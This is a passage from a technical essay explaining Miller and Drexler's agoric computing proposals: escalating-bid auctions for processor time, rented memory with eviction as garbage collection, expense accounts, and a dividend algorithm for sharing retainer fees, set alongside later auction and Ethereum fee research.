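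Encapsulation stops a client from seizing a consultant's code, but it does not make the consultant deliver what it promised. Miller and colleagues compare their rules for creating objects to property law, message passing to contract law, and encapsulation to tort law, which protects people from interference. The comparison with contract law seems the weakest, because sending a message transfers a right immediately, while much of contract law deals with promises to transfer something later.

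Miller and Drexler's remedy is an escrow program. If Alice wants to trade 10 dollars for seven of Bob's shares, the program collects the money and the shares, and completes the exchange only if both arrive. Otherwise, it returns whatever it received. This works because a computer can check a balance, but if Bob had promised a good translation, someone would have to judge it. An object can also send false information in a legitimate message. Encapsulation only prevents the sender from tampering directly with the receiver's internals, which they call "the equivalent of brain surgery", so the receiver can still reject the information.

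The capability rules also do not determine who should own what at the start. Each object begins with whatever its creator gives it, and the chain of creators leads back to a person who controls the machine. That person could give one object all the memory and another none. Trade can correct a poor allocation, but an object with nothing to sell cannot take part.

Miller and Drexler saw "no moral argument for ensuring the freedom, dignity, and autonomy of simple programs", and wanted to trust objects with resources only if prices led them to decisions that served the general interest. A program in their system owns memory because the arrangement is useful to others, much as a department owns its budget.

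Encapsulation is stronger than legal property in one respect, because a computer system whose foundations have no bugs can make trespass impossible, whereas a court can only punish it afterward. Legal scholars have also noticed the resemblance. Henry Smith (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, rejected the popular view of property as a bundle of detachable rights, and stressed information costs and the way property's features work together. Merrill, in *Property as Modularity*, describes Smith's theory as based on modularity, the division of a complex system into largely separate parts, and says his reaction is "largely positive with reservations". This work supports the view that property and encapsulation solve similar problems, but it isn't evidence that programs would trade well.

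### From property to institutions

Secure property keeps plans from interfering with one another but does not coordinate them. Miller and Bill Tulloh took up this problem in *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (2006), their chapter for Lavoie's memorial volume. They argued that Austrian economists had concentrated on abstract rules and prices and largely neglected everyday institutions such as shop fronts and standardized contracts. This criticism partly applies to the 1988 papers too, although those do discuss message protocols.

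Liberty Matters' *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (2018) gives the example of Claire, who wants to send her mother a birthday card, and Paul, who happens to specialize in carrying birthday cards from Claire to her mother. Their plans fit perfectly, but Paul's service doesn't help if Claire wants to write to her sister. A post office, by contrast, takes any envelope to any address, and Claire can use it without knowing how letters travel or explaining why she writes.

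Programmers call such a meeting point an *abstraction boundary*. It fixes what the client may ask for, but the client's reasons and the provider's methods can change. The boundary can also grow without disrupting existing plans. For example, a post office that introduces tracked delivery can still accept ordinary letters. Tulloh and Miller compare encapsulation to property and abstraction boundaries to everyday institutions, and argue that coordination needs both. There is a trade-off in how much a boundary should reveal. According to Liberty Matters' *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions* (2018), knowing more about other people's actions makes plans easier to coordinate, but unexpected change more easily disrupts plans that depend on too much detail.

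By 2017, in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, Miller and Tulloh were treating permission as one of six ways to make an agent, human or software, more likely to do what somebody wants. The other five are choosing the agent, inspecting how it works, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. Someone sending a parcel picks a courier with a good reputation, hands over the parcel and nothing else, writes the address, pays, and tracks the delivery. Capabilities deal with the handing over, so they can keep the courier away from everything else in the house but can't stop the courier from losing the parcel.

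## How would a processor auction its time?

Drexler and Miller proposed auctioning every *time slice*, or short turn on the processor, so that programs with urgent work could pay to run at once and others could wait until the price fell. Demand for a processor can jump from one moment to the next, so the price would have to change just as fast.

The simplest auction would keep a list of bids and always run the highest bidder. But a *process*, meaning a program that has started and not yet finished, can raise its bid only while the processor is running it. If a waiting process has bid 30 credits for a slice of processor time and the going price is 40, it can't raise its bid and won't run again unless the price falls. Drexler and Miller compared the problem to selling "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd".

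### Choosing a kind of auction

They considered five standard auctions:

| Auction | How it sets the price | Can a sleeping process take part? |
|---|---|---|
| English | Buyers outbid one another until nobody will go higher | No |
| Dutch | The seller lowers the price until a buyer accepts | No |
| Double | Buyers raise their offers and sellers lower theirs until they meet | No |
| First-price sealed bid | The highest bidder pays their own bid | Yes |
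| Second-price sealed bid | The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid | Yes |

English, Dutch and double auctions, at least in their simple forms, need buyers who can react during the sale. A sealed bid can stay on a list while the bidder is inactive, so the remaining choice was whether winners should pay their own bid or the next-highest bid.

Suppose a slice is worth 40 credits to a program and the best rival bid is 30. In a first-price auction, the program does best by bidding 31, which gives its programmer a reason to write code that guesses rival bids. Drexler and Miller thought this guessing served no useful purpose. In a second-price auction, any bid above 30 wins and costs 30, so bidding 31 instead of 40 saves nothing, and it would lose the slice if the rival had bid 35. If the rival had bid 45, a bid of 50 would win, but the program would pay 45 for something worth 40. The best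 bid is therefore 40, so the program only has to estimate what the slice is worth to it.

The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that honest bidding is the best strategy in such a sale whatever the other buyers do. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák (2022) point out in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* that this holds if everyone bids at the same time. It can fail if the seller reveals each bid before the next buyer makes one, because later buyers can then adjust their bids to the earlier ones.

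Drexler and Miller also cited laboratory experiments with people, in which English and second-price auctions led to efficient markets and Dutch and first-price auctions did less well. Second-price auctions are rare outside the laboratory. Brown University's *ascending auctions* attributes the popularity of English auctions partly to their transparency and partly to bidders needing less thought to decide what an item is worth to them, but neither advantage helps much when the bidder is a process that isn't running.

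### Bids that rise while a process waits

A sealed bid that is too low can still wait forever. Drexler and Miller's solution was to make waiting bids rise automatically, in what they called an *escalating-bid auction*. They asked readers to picture an auction house full of escalators, "admittedly a strange image". The first bid sets the height at which a process steps on, and the escalator then carries the bid upward at a fixed rate:

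bid now = initial bid + escalation rate × slices waited

A first bid of 20 credits on an escalator that rises 5 credits per slice reaches 40 after four slices.

The auction house does not need to update every bid at every slice. It treats the first bid as a head start, since a bid of 20 at this rate is the same as a bid of zero placed four slices earlier. For each bid it records a *virtual bid-time*:

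virtual bid-time = time of entry − initial bid / escalation rate

On an escalator that rises by 5 per slice, a bid of 20 that arrives at slice 100 gets the virtual bid-time 96, and at slice 104 it is worth 5 × (104 − 96) = 40. All the bids on one escalator rise at the same rate, so their order never changes, and the auction house only has to put each new bid in the right place.

One escalator stands still and holds fixed bids. It suits a task that is worth doing only if processor time is cheap enough. Two idle processes also wait there with bids of zero. When there is no higher bid, one of them runs and pays the other's bid of zero. On a moving escalator, a first bid can be negative, which guarantees a delay. A bid of −50 that rises by 5 credits per slice takes ten slices to reach zero. The auction house also caps the first bid, so a process can board only at, say, the first five floors.

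To enter, a process gives the auction house its bid and access to an account. The house immediately withdraws enough to cover the worst-case cost of handling the bid. This works like an escrow, because the house holds the money for its work before it does any. At the start of each slice, it then:

1. compares the top bids on all the escalators and picks the highest;
2. moves up the bid behind it and notes the highest bid that remains;
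3. charges the winner that second-highest bid and runs it for one slice.

Suppose the escalators look like this:

| Escalator | Rise per slice | Top bid | Next bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Slow | 2 | 33 | 28 |
| Stationary | 0 | 30 | 12 |

The process bidding 40 wins and pays 35. If the auction house skipped step 2 and compared only the top bids, it would charge 33, which is too little.

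The winner's account must cover its full bid of 40, even though the charge is only 35, so a bid is effectively limited to what its account can pay. If the account holds 25, the house removes the bid without running the process and enters a new bid of 25 on the stationary escalator. The process then runs only if the price falls to 25. If the account holds 37, the new bid of 37 is still the highest and wins at 35.

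Drexler and Miller wanted to prevent a process from forcing a high price on a competitor while avoiding that price itself, but the auction they describe seems to leave one way to do this. The auction house checks only the highest bidder's account, so a process with almost no money can let its bid rise to second place and increase the price the winner pays. It loses its position only when its bid becomes the highest. Checking the second bidder's account as well would prevent this.

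The auction takes little computation. Placing or removing a bid takes time proportional to log N, where N is the number of bids on that escalator. This means about ten comparisons for a thousand bids and about twenty for a million. Finding the two highest bids takes time proportional to M, the number of escalators, regardless of how many processes are waiting. Drexler and Miller judged the overhead per decision comparable to that of the schedulers already in use.

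### Why a process with enough money always runs

First-come, first-served scheduling guarantees that every process eventually runs, a property called *non-starvation*. Drexler and Miller needed the same guarantee from an auction, and they gave two arguments for it.

If the price stays high in an open system, owners can profit by adding processors, and programs have a reason to delay work or run it elsewhere. The price therefore has some upper limit, and a bid that keeps rising will eventually exceed it. If the price never goes above 100 credits, a bid that starts at zero and rises by 5 per slice wins within about 20 slices.

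This argument fails if too many programs ignore the price, and then the maximum first bid becomes important. If the maximum is 50 credits and a process Z starts from zero on the fastest escalator, which rises by 5 per slice, Z's bid reaches 50 after ten slices and soon passes it. From then on, no new bid can start above Z's or rise faster, so only processes already bidding more than Z can run first. If there are 30 of them, Z runs after about 30 more slices.

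The second guarantee applies only to the fastest escalator. New bids on that escalator can keep overtaking a bid on a slower one. Z also needs enough money in its account to cover its bid when its turn comes. In the papers, a *well-funded object* has ample money for the work it starts and usually represents a human user. A process that runs out of money may never run, which is intentional, since its user has stopped paying for it.

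### The steady price and each process's share

The papers recommend that programs with no strategy of their own bid zero on the fastest escalator by default, and do so again after every run. If a fixed group of processes keeps bidding zero, even on different escalators, simple arithmetic gives the price.

In every slice, each waiting bid rises by its escalator's rate. If n processes ride an escalator with rate R, their bids together rise by n × R. Meanwhile, one process wins, and its bid drops from roughly the price P back to zero. The total of all the bids stays steady only if the amount that leaves equals the amount added:

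P = sum over all escalators of (number of bids × rise per slice)

A bid that rises at rate R takes P/R slices to climb from zero to P, so the process gets about R/P of the processor's time.

Take ten processes on an escalator that rises by 4 credits per slice and ten on one that rises by 2. The price is

P = 10 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 60

Each fast process gets 4/60 = 1/15 of the time, and each slow one gets 2/60 = 1/30. With ten of each, the shares add up to one, so the processor is fully busy. A fast process pays 60 credits once every 15 slices, an average of 4 credits per slice. This equals its escalation rate, so choosing an escalator means choosing a rate of spending.

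The formula assumes that there are many bids and that they are evenly spread, so the second-highest bid is close to the highest. In this example, if the winners follow the regular order fast, fast, slow, the highest bid is always 60 and the second-highest is 56 or 58, which makes the average charge just under 57. The approximation is poor with only two processes, both at rate 4. The formula gives 8, but when one process's bid reaches 8, the other's is at 4, so the winner pays 4.

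When every process uses the default, the auction becomes round-robin scheduling again. The greedy owner from the earlier example, who ran 11 of the 20 processes on a machine, would still get 55 percent of the time. At a rate of 4, that owner would now spend about 44 credits per slice and each other owner about 4, so running extra processes is no longer free. The extra processes still hurt the other owners, whose 4 credits buy half as much time as before.

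If no program responds to the price, the price also contains no information about what the work is worth. Doubling both rates in the example would raise the price to 120 and leave every share unchanged. An operating system could produce those shares without money by giving fast processes twice the weight of slow ones. The auction improves on this weighting only when some programs wait for a lower price or move to a cheaper machine.

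When the price does fluctuate, a faster escalator costs more per slice. A bid that rises quickly meets the price almost wherever it is, even at the top of a spike. A slow bid usually stays below short spikes and wins when the price dips. A program can therefore pay for speed, save money by waiting, or choose something in between by placing a positive first bid on a slow escalator. Programmers can also have another program review a bid regularly and replace it as conditions change.

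### Expense accounts

Most programs run at another program's request, so the client has to pay for the consultant's processor time. In *Incentive Engineering*, every process draws on an *expense account* and includes access to that account in each request it sends. The consultant pays for its work from the client's account and passes the same account along with its own requests. When the engineer in the earlier example asks about a metal bracket, one account can pay for both the modelling program and the materials database, and their programmers don't have to write any extra code. Act 2, an experimental language from MIT's AI laboratory, already limited processor use in the same way, through mechanisms called sponsors.

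Under the default rule, consultants charge only their costs. A consultant that wants to charge more, or to offer a discount, can pay for its processor time from a different account and take money from the client's account by any rule it likes. This means a dishonest or faulty consultant could drain the client's account.

A client can limit its loss by putting a fixed sum, say 50 credits, in a new account and sending that instead. The money in this *capped account* may run out just before the consultant finishes, and the client then pays 50 credits for no answer. A consultant that needs at least 80 credits to finish can protect itself by moving that amount into its own account before it starts.

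A *shadow account* passes every charge on to the real account and keeps a running total. When the consultant finishes, the client can use the total to decide whether to ask the same consultant again.

### Charging by random sample

For very small processes, even this auction would take too much effort. Drexler and Miller suggested that an ordinary round-robin scheduler buy time in bulk at the auction and divide it among them. To recover the cost without recording every turn, the scheduler would check at random moments which process was running and charge only that one.

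If T is the average time between checks, each charge is

charge = T × current price of processor time

If checks come every 100 milliseconds on average and the price is 2 credits per millisecond, each charge is 200 credits. A process that runs 5 percent of the time is running at about one check in twenty, so it pays an average of 10 credits per 100 milliseconds, which is the correct price for the 5 milliseconds it used. The checks follow a Poisson process, so the time since the last check doesn't help predict the next one. A process therefore cannot avoid paying by stopping just before a check.

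Over a period as short as ten seconds, this process would be charged five times on average, but three or seven charges would be quite normal. The method suits programs that run for a long time or have enough money to cover more charges than average. Drexler and Miller note that it gives the right incentives only if programs base their decisions on average costs and ignore risk.

### When bidders can wait

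Vickrey's argument for honest bidding covers a single sale, but a processor sells slices of time all day, and a process that loses one can often use the next. Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, shows what this changes, using the example of an ice-cream seller who can make one cone an hour. Like processor time, the cones can't be stored. Two customers, who value a cone at 100 and 80, can buy in either the first or second hour. A third, who values one at 60, can buy only in the second.

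If everyone bids honestly in second-price sales, the first customer wins the first cone and pays 80, and the second customer pays 60 an hour later. But if the first customer bids 61 instead, the second customer takes the first cone for 61 and the first customer gets the next one for 60, saving 20. Honest bidding isn't the best strategy here because a buyer who can wait can choose which rivals to bid against. It would be the best strategy if every buyer had to buy immediately or not at all.

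The trick costs the seller money, but the cones still go to the two people who value them most. It depends on a good guess about the second hour, since a new customer willing to pay 90 would have made waiting more expensive. Bidders therefore have a reason to guess at each other's bids again, which Drexler and Miller chose second-price auctions to avoid. Owners of computing jobs can mislead a scheduler in other ways too. Porter's *Mechanism Design for Online Real-Time Scheduling* considers owners who submit a job late, exaggerate its length, or misstate its value or deadline.

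An escalating bid starts at zero, or at any level its owner chooses, and by the time it wins, its amount mainly reflects how long it has waited rather than what the slice is worth. The second-price argument therefore best fits fixed bids on the stationary escalator. When many processes are waiting on the moving escalators, the second-price rule makes little difference, because the winning bid is usually only slightly above the next.

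A later version of the escalator had no second-price rule. The software developer Dan Finlay proposed it in *EIP-2593* (2020) for Ethereum, a shared ledger that charges fees to record transactions in batches called blocks. A sender would set a starting fee, a maximum, and the time at which the fee reaches the maximum. If the fee rose from 10 to 50 over 20 blocks, a sender whose transaction was accepted after five blocks would pay 20, whatever anyone else had bid. Finlay's main argument was that senders would no longer need to return to sign a new bid when the first was too low, a problem much like that of the sleeping process. Finlay expected the escalator to outperform a rival plan, EIP-1559, but offered no simulation. Ethereum adopted EIP-1559, and Finlay's proposal stalled.

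Bidders on moving escalators also have to choose a rate, and research on queues suggests how they might choose. In *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue*, Haviv and Ravner (2015) analysed a queue in which each customer's priority rises steadily with waiting time, as a zero bid does on an escalator. Customers pay on arrival for a faster rise. If waiting costs everyone the same, they all buy the same rate, so the server takes them in order of arrival, as it would if nobody had paid.

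Each customer's payment comes to

payment = cost of the customer's wait × share of time the server is busy

When a server is busy 90 percent of the time and all customers have the same waiting costs, each spends nine-tenths of the cost of their wait on priority but gains none over the others. Nobody can safely stop paying, because if everyone else paid nothing, one customer could jump to the front for almost nothing. When waiting costs differ, the customers with the most to lose buy the fastest rise in priority, so the payments help sort urgent work from the rest. The 1988 auction charges only processes that run, and inside one owner's machine the money returns to the owner, so the waste there should be smaller.

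### How much harm could strategic bidding do?

*Bayesian Sequential Auctions* (2012) reports that when sellers hold second-price auctions one after another, the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the best allocation, even if the bidders know one another's values. For that reason, the paper studies first-price auctions, whereas Drexler and Miller chose second-price ones. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical processor auction would go badly.

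Babaioff and Nisan (2025), in *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders*, reached a more encouraging result for Ethereum's fee system. The system sets a price for each block, raising it by up to an eighth after a full block and lowering it by up to an eighth after an empty one. Bidders can wait until the price is low enough. They proved that if transactions lose no value by waiting, the total value of those processed comes close to the best possible, given some extra blocks at the end. They did not study strategic bidding. The proof also needs blocks that can sometimes exceed their target size, whereas a processor can't fit extra work into a second that is already full. And if some bidders lose part of their value by waiting, as many programs with deadlines would, no method that decides without knowing future requests can guarantee a result close to the best.

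Strategic bidders may also try to change future prices. Drexler and Miller had suggested that data packets could bid for network channels just as processes bid for time slices. In *Bring Your Own Objective*, Narang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) designed such a system, DMart, for data centres. It holds a second-price auction on every network link once per round-trip time, the time a signal takes to reach its destination and return. They warn that a bidder whose transfer is not urgent might bid high early on, so that rivals miss their deadlines and drop out, and then finish the transfer at a low price.

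DMart makes this harder by showing bidders only a rough summary of prices across the network and by billing each transfer once, when it ends. In simulations, it halved the number of missed deadlines compared with pFabric, a scheduler that favours short transfers. Narang and colleagues still rely on bidders to follow certain rules. Hiding current prices is also a drawback for an agoric system, since programs need prices to decide when to wait and where to run.

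### Settings the authors left open

Drexler and Miller did not say how to choose the maximum first bid. A low maximum stops an urgent job from jumping the queue, while a high one weakens the guarantee for everyone else. If a waiting bid rises by 5 credits per slice, newcomers can no longer outbid it after ten slices with a maximum of 50, or after a thousand slices with a maximum of 5,000.

They also left open how many escalators there should be and how fast each should rise. Having more escalators lets programs express more precisely how urgent their work is, but makes picking a winner slower. The rates also have to suit the usual price, since a bid that rises by 1 credit per slice takes 10,000 slices to reach 10,000 credits. An auction house could add and remove escalators as demand changed, or sell several slices as a block. Its owner could also reserve part of the processor's time for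 a different kind of sale, such as advance contracts for programs with strict deadlines.

The last open question was how to charge for storing bids. A fixed bid on the stationary escalator may wait indefinitely for the price to reach it, and it takes up memory the whole time.

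## How would memory be rented, and what happens to a program that cannot pay?

A program uses processor time only while it runs, but it can occupy memory long after anyone needs it. Drexler and Miller therefore proposed charging rent for as long as an object stays in memory. A *landlord*, either the memory's owner or a program acting for the owner, collects the rent and evicts objects that don't pay, so rent also serves as garbage collection.

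### The rental auction

The landlord's auction house keeps two lists. The *bid list* contains requests for memory, each with an amount and the rent offered per unit of memory per unit of time. The *drop list* contains the blocks that tenants hold, each with the rent at which its tenant would give it up.

To fill empty space, the house accepts bids from the highest down until it reaches one that is too big for the space left. It stops there, and that unsuccessful bid sets the rent for every tenant. Suppose 180 kilobytes are free and these are the highest bids, in credits per kilobyte per hour:

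| Bidder | Wants | Offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 KB | 9 | Gets the space |
| B | 60 KB | 8 | Gets the space |
| C | 50 KB | 7 | Does not fit, and sets the rent |
| D | 10 KB | 6 | Waits |

After A and B get their memory, 20 kilobytes remain. C needs 50, which doesn't fit, so its offer of 7 sets the rent for everyone, including programs that were already renting. D's request would fit, but D offered less than the rent. As in the processor auction, A would save nothing by offering 8 instead of 9.

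*Incentive Engineering* calculates how much memory this wastes on a machine with 10 megabytes. The hardware divides the memory into one-kilobyte blocks and can combine blocks from anywhere, so scattered gaps are still usable. No request may exceed 1 percent of the total, or 100 kilobytes. The house stops accepting bids only when the next one doesn't fit, so less than 100 kilobytes is left over and at least 99 percent of the memory is in use.

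An object that needs more than 100 kilobytes has to bid several times. If its last bid fails, that bid may set the rent on all its other blocks, so it has a reason to bid low on the last one. The 99 percent figure also depends on programs wanting more memory than there is. Drexler and Miller expected this because, if memory were free, programs would store any result they might reuse.

When a new bid arrives, the house may have to ask a tenant to leave. Suppose a newcomer offers 12 credits for 60 kilobytes. The house has 20 free, and the tenant with the lowest drop price, 8 credits, holds 40. The house asks this tenant to leave or raise that price. If the tenant leaves, it gets back the unused part of its rent, and the rent stays at 7. If it names 12 or more, and every other tenant's drop price is also at least 12, the newcomer has to wait, and the rent rises to 12 for everyone because the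 newcomer's bid is now the highest unsuccessful one.

Programs that rent memory pay in advance, so they can't use it and disappear before the bill arrives. They also pay a deposit for clearing the block afterwards and, if the lease includes it, erasing the contents. Rent periods are shorter when rents are high, which keeps each payment about the same size. A lease can also promise notice before rent is due, giving the program time to raise money, find cheaper storage or finish its work. Blockchains later introduced storage charges too.

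The auction depends on competition between landlords. A landlord with many rivals earns most by filling its memory, but one without rivals could push up the rent by leaving some memory empty or entering a false bid just below the winning ones.

### Eviction as garbage collection

Popular consultants can pay their rent from the fees they charge for each use. Others may be valuable but almost never used, and Drexler and Miller give the example of an object that holds plans for the next asteroid impact. Such an object charges its clients a *retainer fee* for staying available. To do this, it must be able to identify its clients, but an ordinary reference leads only from the client to the consultant.

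An object that no other object refers to has no clients to bill, so its money runs out and the landlord evicts it. Drexler and Miller called this the *market sweep*. When an object is evicted, a rival is always willing to pay more for the space, since otherwise the rent would be zero. Eviction should therefore usually make the contents of memory more useful, although a rival may win because its owner has a bigger budget.

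When rent is due, an object compares its balance with a target reserve. If the target is 40 credits and it has 12, it requests 28 from its clients, divided by a rule that has to deal with clients that try to leave payment to others. If some don't pay, it requests the rest from those that did. If it is still short, it sends every client an *alert*, an emergency request for the missing money. A client that can't pay forwards the alert to its own clients, and so on until it reaches an object with enough money. If all of an object's clients reject its alert, the object liquidates itself.

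Drexler and Miller considered two simpler schemes. Objects could send alerts for every bill, but the messages would multiply until they cost too much. Or objects could hold enough cash for the worst possible bill, but nobody could know how large that bill would be, and garbage with large reserves would stay in memory indefinitely.

### A ring of useless objects across three companies

The case that best supports the design involves companies that distrust one another. Suppose objects A, B and C are on three different companies' machines. B refers to A, C refers to B, and A refers to C, but nothing else needs any of them. Each company sees that an outside object still refers to its own, so it can't safely delete it.

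The common method, counting the references to each object, fails here because every object in the ring is referenced by another. *A Survey of Distributed Garbage Collection Techniques* confirms that methods based on counting cannot collect such rings, and in *Distributed garbage collection*, Instantiations tells users of its Smalltalk programming system to break them by hand. In 1996 the software company Electric Communities warned that if a routine event left behind a dead ring each time it occurred, the rings could soon fill a server.

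One solution is to move all the objects in the ring to a single machine, where an ordinary collector can detect that nothing outside the ring refers to them. Drexler and Miller credit this method to Bishop's *Computer systems with a very large address space and garbage collection* (1977). But moving an object would break encapsulation, because the new machine's owner could read its contents. These may include secret data and capabilities, perhaps even one for a company's bank account.

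Under the rent system, nobody has to move anything. Take a ring like one that Drexler and Miller draw, in which A owes 6 credits of rent per period. To keep the sums simple, ignore the rent on B and C. While the ring is still useful, an outside object D also refers to B, so B divides its bill equally between C and D:

1. A bills B for 6 credits.
2. B bills C and D for 3 each.
3. C bills A for 3, so next time A has to bill B for 9.

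The charges settle when A bills B for 12 credits. C provides 6 of them, which return to A, and D pays the other 6, which equal the rent.

Now D drops its reference. Every period 6 credits leave the ring and none enter. If the three objects have 60 credits between them, they can last at most ten periods. Alerts don't save them, because each alert has an identifier and an object refuses any alert it has already received. Each landlord only has to check whether its own tenant has paid, so no company needs to look inside another's object or know that there is a ring.

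Electric Communities later found a way to collect rings without charging rent or moving objects. When an object loses a reference, its machine may mark it as suspect and query the objects that still refer to it, to check whether anything on their own machines needs them. Those that can't confirm this forward the query to the objects that refer to them. An object that receives the same query twice replies that the sender can disregard that path. If no object replies that it is needed, the suspect is garbage.

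So rent isn't necessary for finding rings, but it discourages false claims. A machine that always answers yes could tie up another company's memory for free if it didn't have to keep paying rent.

A simpler remedy is to delete objects after a period without use, as many websites do with a visitor's session. Orendorff, in *Speculations on Erlang*, expected this to be good enough. In the same discussion, Miller pointed out that a machine's owner can shut down a program even if remote objects refer to it. A time limit needs no auction, but someone has to choose it without a price to show how scarce memory is.

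### How much a reference is worth

Programmers also call a reference a *pointer*, and some languages already had two kinds. A *strong pointer* keeps an object in memory. A *weak pointer* lets a program use an object while it exists but doesn't keep it in memory. *Incentive Engineering* treats these as two extremes, with a strong pointer as an unlimited promise to pay rent and a weak pointer as a promise to pay almost nothing.

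The proposal adds a *threshold pointer*, whose holder pays rent on the object it points to, called a consultant, only up to a limit. Several clients can combine their limits. If three clients would pay up to 3, 4 and 5 credits per period, together they can keep a consultant whose rent is 12, though none of them could pay for it alone. If the rent rises above their combined limit, the consultant may disappear. A program that uses threshold pointers has to handle this, as programs already handle a broken connection or a file that won't open.

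### Two guarantees, and a race against time

Drexler and Miller wanted the system to meet two conditions:

- The system never evicts an object that a well-funded object can reach through a chain of strong pointers.
- It eventually removes every object that has no references and can't get others to refer to it or pay it.

The first guarantee can fail if an alert takes too long. Suppose 50 objects separate a consultant from the user who would pay for it, and each takes 20 milliseconds to pass on a message. The alert takes one second to reach the user, and the money takes another second to come back. If the landlord gives one second's notice, it evicts the consultant even though the user was willing to pay. Drexler and Miller admitted that the guarantee holds only if alerts take negligible time compared with rent periods, and called this the outstanding open problem. They printed code for the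 alerts in an appendix but had never run it.

Larger reserves would make alerts rarer, but objects can't build them by requesting a little more than they last spent, because in a ring each object's safety margin becomes part of the next one's costs. If three objects each add 10 percent, their requests grow by about a third on every trip round the ring. Drexler and Miller proposed circulating cost estimates separately from the money, so that objects could plan their reserves. The estimates would spread slowly, especially in rings, so some emergencies would remain.

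They also suggested that an object might gamble. Suppose it has $50, receives an alert that it must pay $100, and would have to spend $10 alerting its own clients to collect the rest. Paying this way costs $110. If it first bets its $50 at double or nothing, its total cost is $50 when it wins and $160 when it loses, an average of $105. They called these numbers absurd, but they expected programs that run lotteries to appear.

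The second guarantee sets no deadline. An abandoned object with 1,000 credits and a rent of 1 credit a day could stay in memory for almost three years.

### Choosing where to keep things

Rent also helps a program decide what to store and where. *Markets and Computation* compares main memory to an expensive business district and a disk to a cheap residential area, with a commute between them that takes time and money. Deciding whether to *cache* something, or keep a copy close at hand, is then like choosing where to locate a business.

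The caching rule, as before, weighs rent against the cost of recomputing a result. With two places to store it, a program has three costs to compare. Suppose recomputing a result costs 3 cents, main memory rents for 15 cents an hour, and disk space rents for 2 cents an hour plus 1 cent for each retrieval. The costs in cents per hour are:

| Requests per hour | Recompute each time | Keep on disk | Keep in main memory |
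|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **1.5** | 2.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | **6** | 15 |
| 20 | 60 | 22 | **15** |

If processor time tripled in price, even the result in the top row would be worth keeping on disk. Speed can also matter. If clients made four requests an hour and paid 3 cents extra per request for an immediate answer, the program would earn another 12 cents an hour in main memory. Its net cost there would fall to 3 cents, less than the 6 cents on disk. Traditional methods of moving data between memory and disk could not account for the value of a prompt answer. The rule leaves out the cost of making the decision, which could easily exceed the savings on a small result.

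### Small objects and archives

Drexler and Miller acknowledged that their scheme has substantially more overhead than ordinary garbage collection. They aimed for about one message per pointer in each rent period. For 100,000 objects with three pointers each, that is 300,000 messages per period, even if there is no garbage. They would not have used the scheme for the tiny pairs of values that programs in the language Lisp constantly create and discard. Instead, a whole Lisp system could rent a large block of memory and use an ordinary collector inside it.

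Longer rent periods reduce the overhead of collecting rent. Most objects become garbage soon after they are created, and those that survive tend to last, a pattern that ordinary garbage collectors already used. Drexler and Miller suggested that an object's rent period should likewise lengthen as it ages.

Eviction is also much less dangerous if it doesn't destroy the object. The landlord could move it to a disk, or to an archive that charges a fixed price for entry. A late payment would then slow the program down, but the program could still recover the object and finish correctly. This works best for large objects, which are the ones worth charging rent for anyway. The object's owner must trust the archive's owner, or eviction would expose the object's contents just as moving the ring to one machine would.

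## Who pays to keep a program that several others use?

A consultant that earns too little from use to cover its rent charges its clients retainer fees. If it has several clients, each would be better off letting the others pay, because the consultant stays in memory for all of them whoever pays. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. Drexler and Miller point out that a program that pays to keep a consultant has higher costs than a competitor that uses it without paying, and will eventually lose on price.

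Splitting the rent equally fails because several clients can pose as one to reduce their share. Suppose the rent is $30 and three clients pay $10 each. Two of them can send their messages through a shared *forwarder*, a small object that relays messages. The consultant now counts two clients and charges each $15, so the two sharing the forwarder pay $7.50 each and the third pays $15. The consultant could stop this only by somehow banning forwarders or by turning new clients away.

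It could instead treat the retainer as an investment and repay it from a surcharge on later uses. To recover $30, the surcharge must be $3 if there will be ten uses and 30 cents if there will be a hundred. The clients can best forecast the number of uses, but they also have reasons to lie. If they share the fee equally and the consultant bases the surcharge on the sum or average of their forecasts, a heavy user gains by forecasting an enormous number, which reduces the surcharge to almost nothing. A light user gains by forecasting zero, which raises the surcharge and therefore the repayments from everyone else.

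Taking the median forecast would limit the effect of extreme answers but discard information. If four clients expect one use each and a fifth expects 100, the median is 1, which predicts a total of 5 uses instead of 104. Drexler and Miller also considered letting clients bid to pay the fee, with the lowest surcharge winning. Clients would then exaggerate their future use so that others would bid lower.

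### The dividend algorithm

Their solution, the *dividend algorithm*, makes a client that forecasts more use pay more of the fee and receive more of the surcharge. Let F be the fee, N_j client j's forecast of its own future uses, and S the sum of all the forecasts. In each round, the consultant:

1. asks every client for its forecast;
2. charges client j its share of the fee, F × N_j / S;
3. raises client j's dividend per use by that payment divided by S, which is F × N_j / S².

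Each time an object uses the consultant, it pays a surcharge equal to the sum of all the dividends, and each client receives its own dividend. The surcharge from one round is F/S, so it repays exactly F if the forecasts are right. An object that never paid a retainer still pays the surcharge, so it can no longer free-ride. A client that pays only part of its share gets a smaller dividend, because the consultant reduces its forecast in proportion.

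The forwarder no longer helps either. If the three clients in the $30 example expect ten uses each, they pay $10 each. A forwarder for two of them would have to forecast 20 uses and pay 20/30 of the fee, or $20, so each of the two would still pay $10. The forwarder could forecast fewer uses, but a false forecast has its own cost.

### What a false forecast costs

Suppose client j goes on to use the consultant n_j times, and everyone together uses it n times. The round affects the client in three ways:

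- it pays F × N_j / S as its share of the fee;
- it pays a surcharge of F/S on each of its own n_j uses;
- it receives F × N_j / S² on each of the n uses, including its own.

Adding the payments and subtracting the dividends gives

net cost = (F/S) × [n_j + N_j × (1 − n/S)]

If the forecasts add up to the true number of uses, S equals n and the last part disappears. The client then pays F × n_j / n, exactly in proportion to its use.

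In *Incentive Engineering*, the fee is 10 credits, and one client and the others as a group will each use the consultant five times. If the others forecast their five uses correctly, the client's costs are:

| Client's forecast | Share of fee | Surcharges paid | Dividends received | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 6.25 |

A client that forecasts zero avoids the fee but pays the same amount in surcharges, and the other clients end up using the consultant for free. A client that forecasts 15 invests as if there would be 20 uses, but there are only ten, so it recovers half its investment.

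### When the other forecasts are wrong

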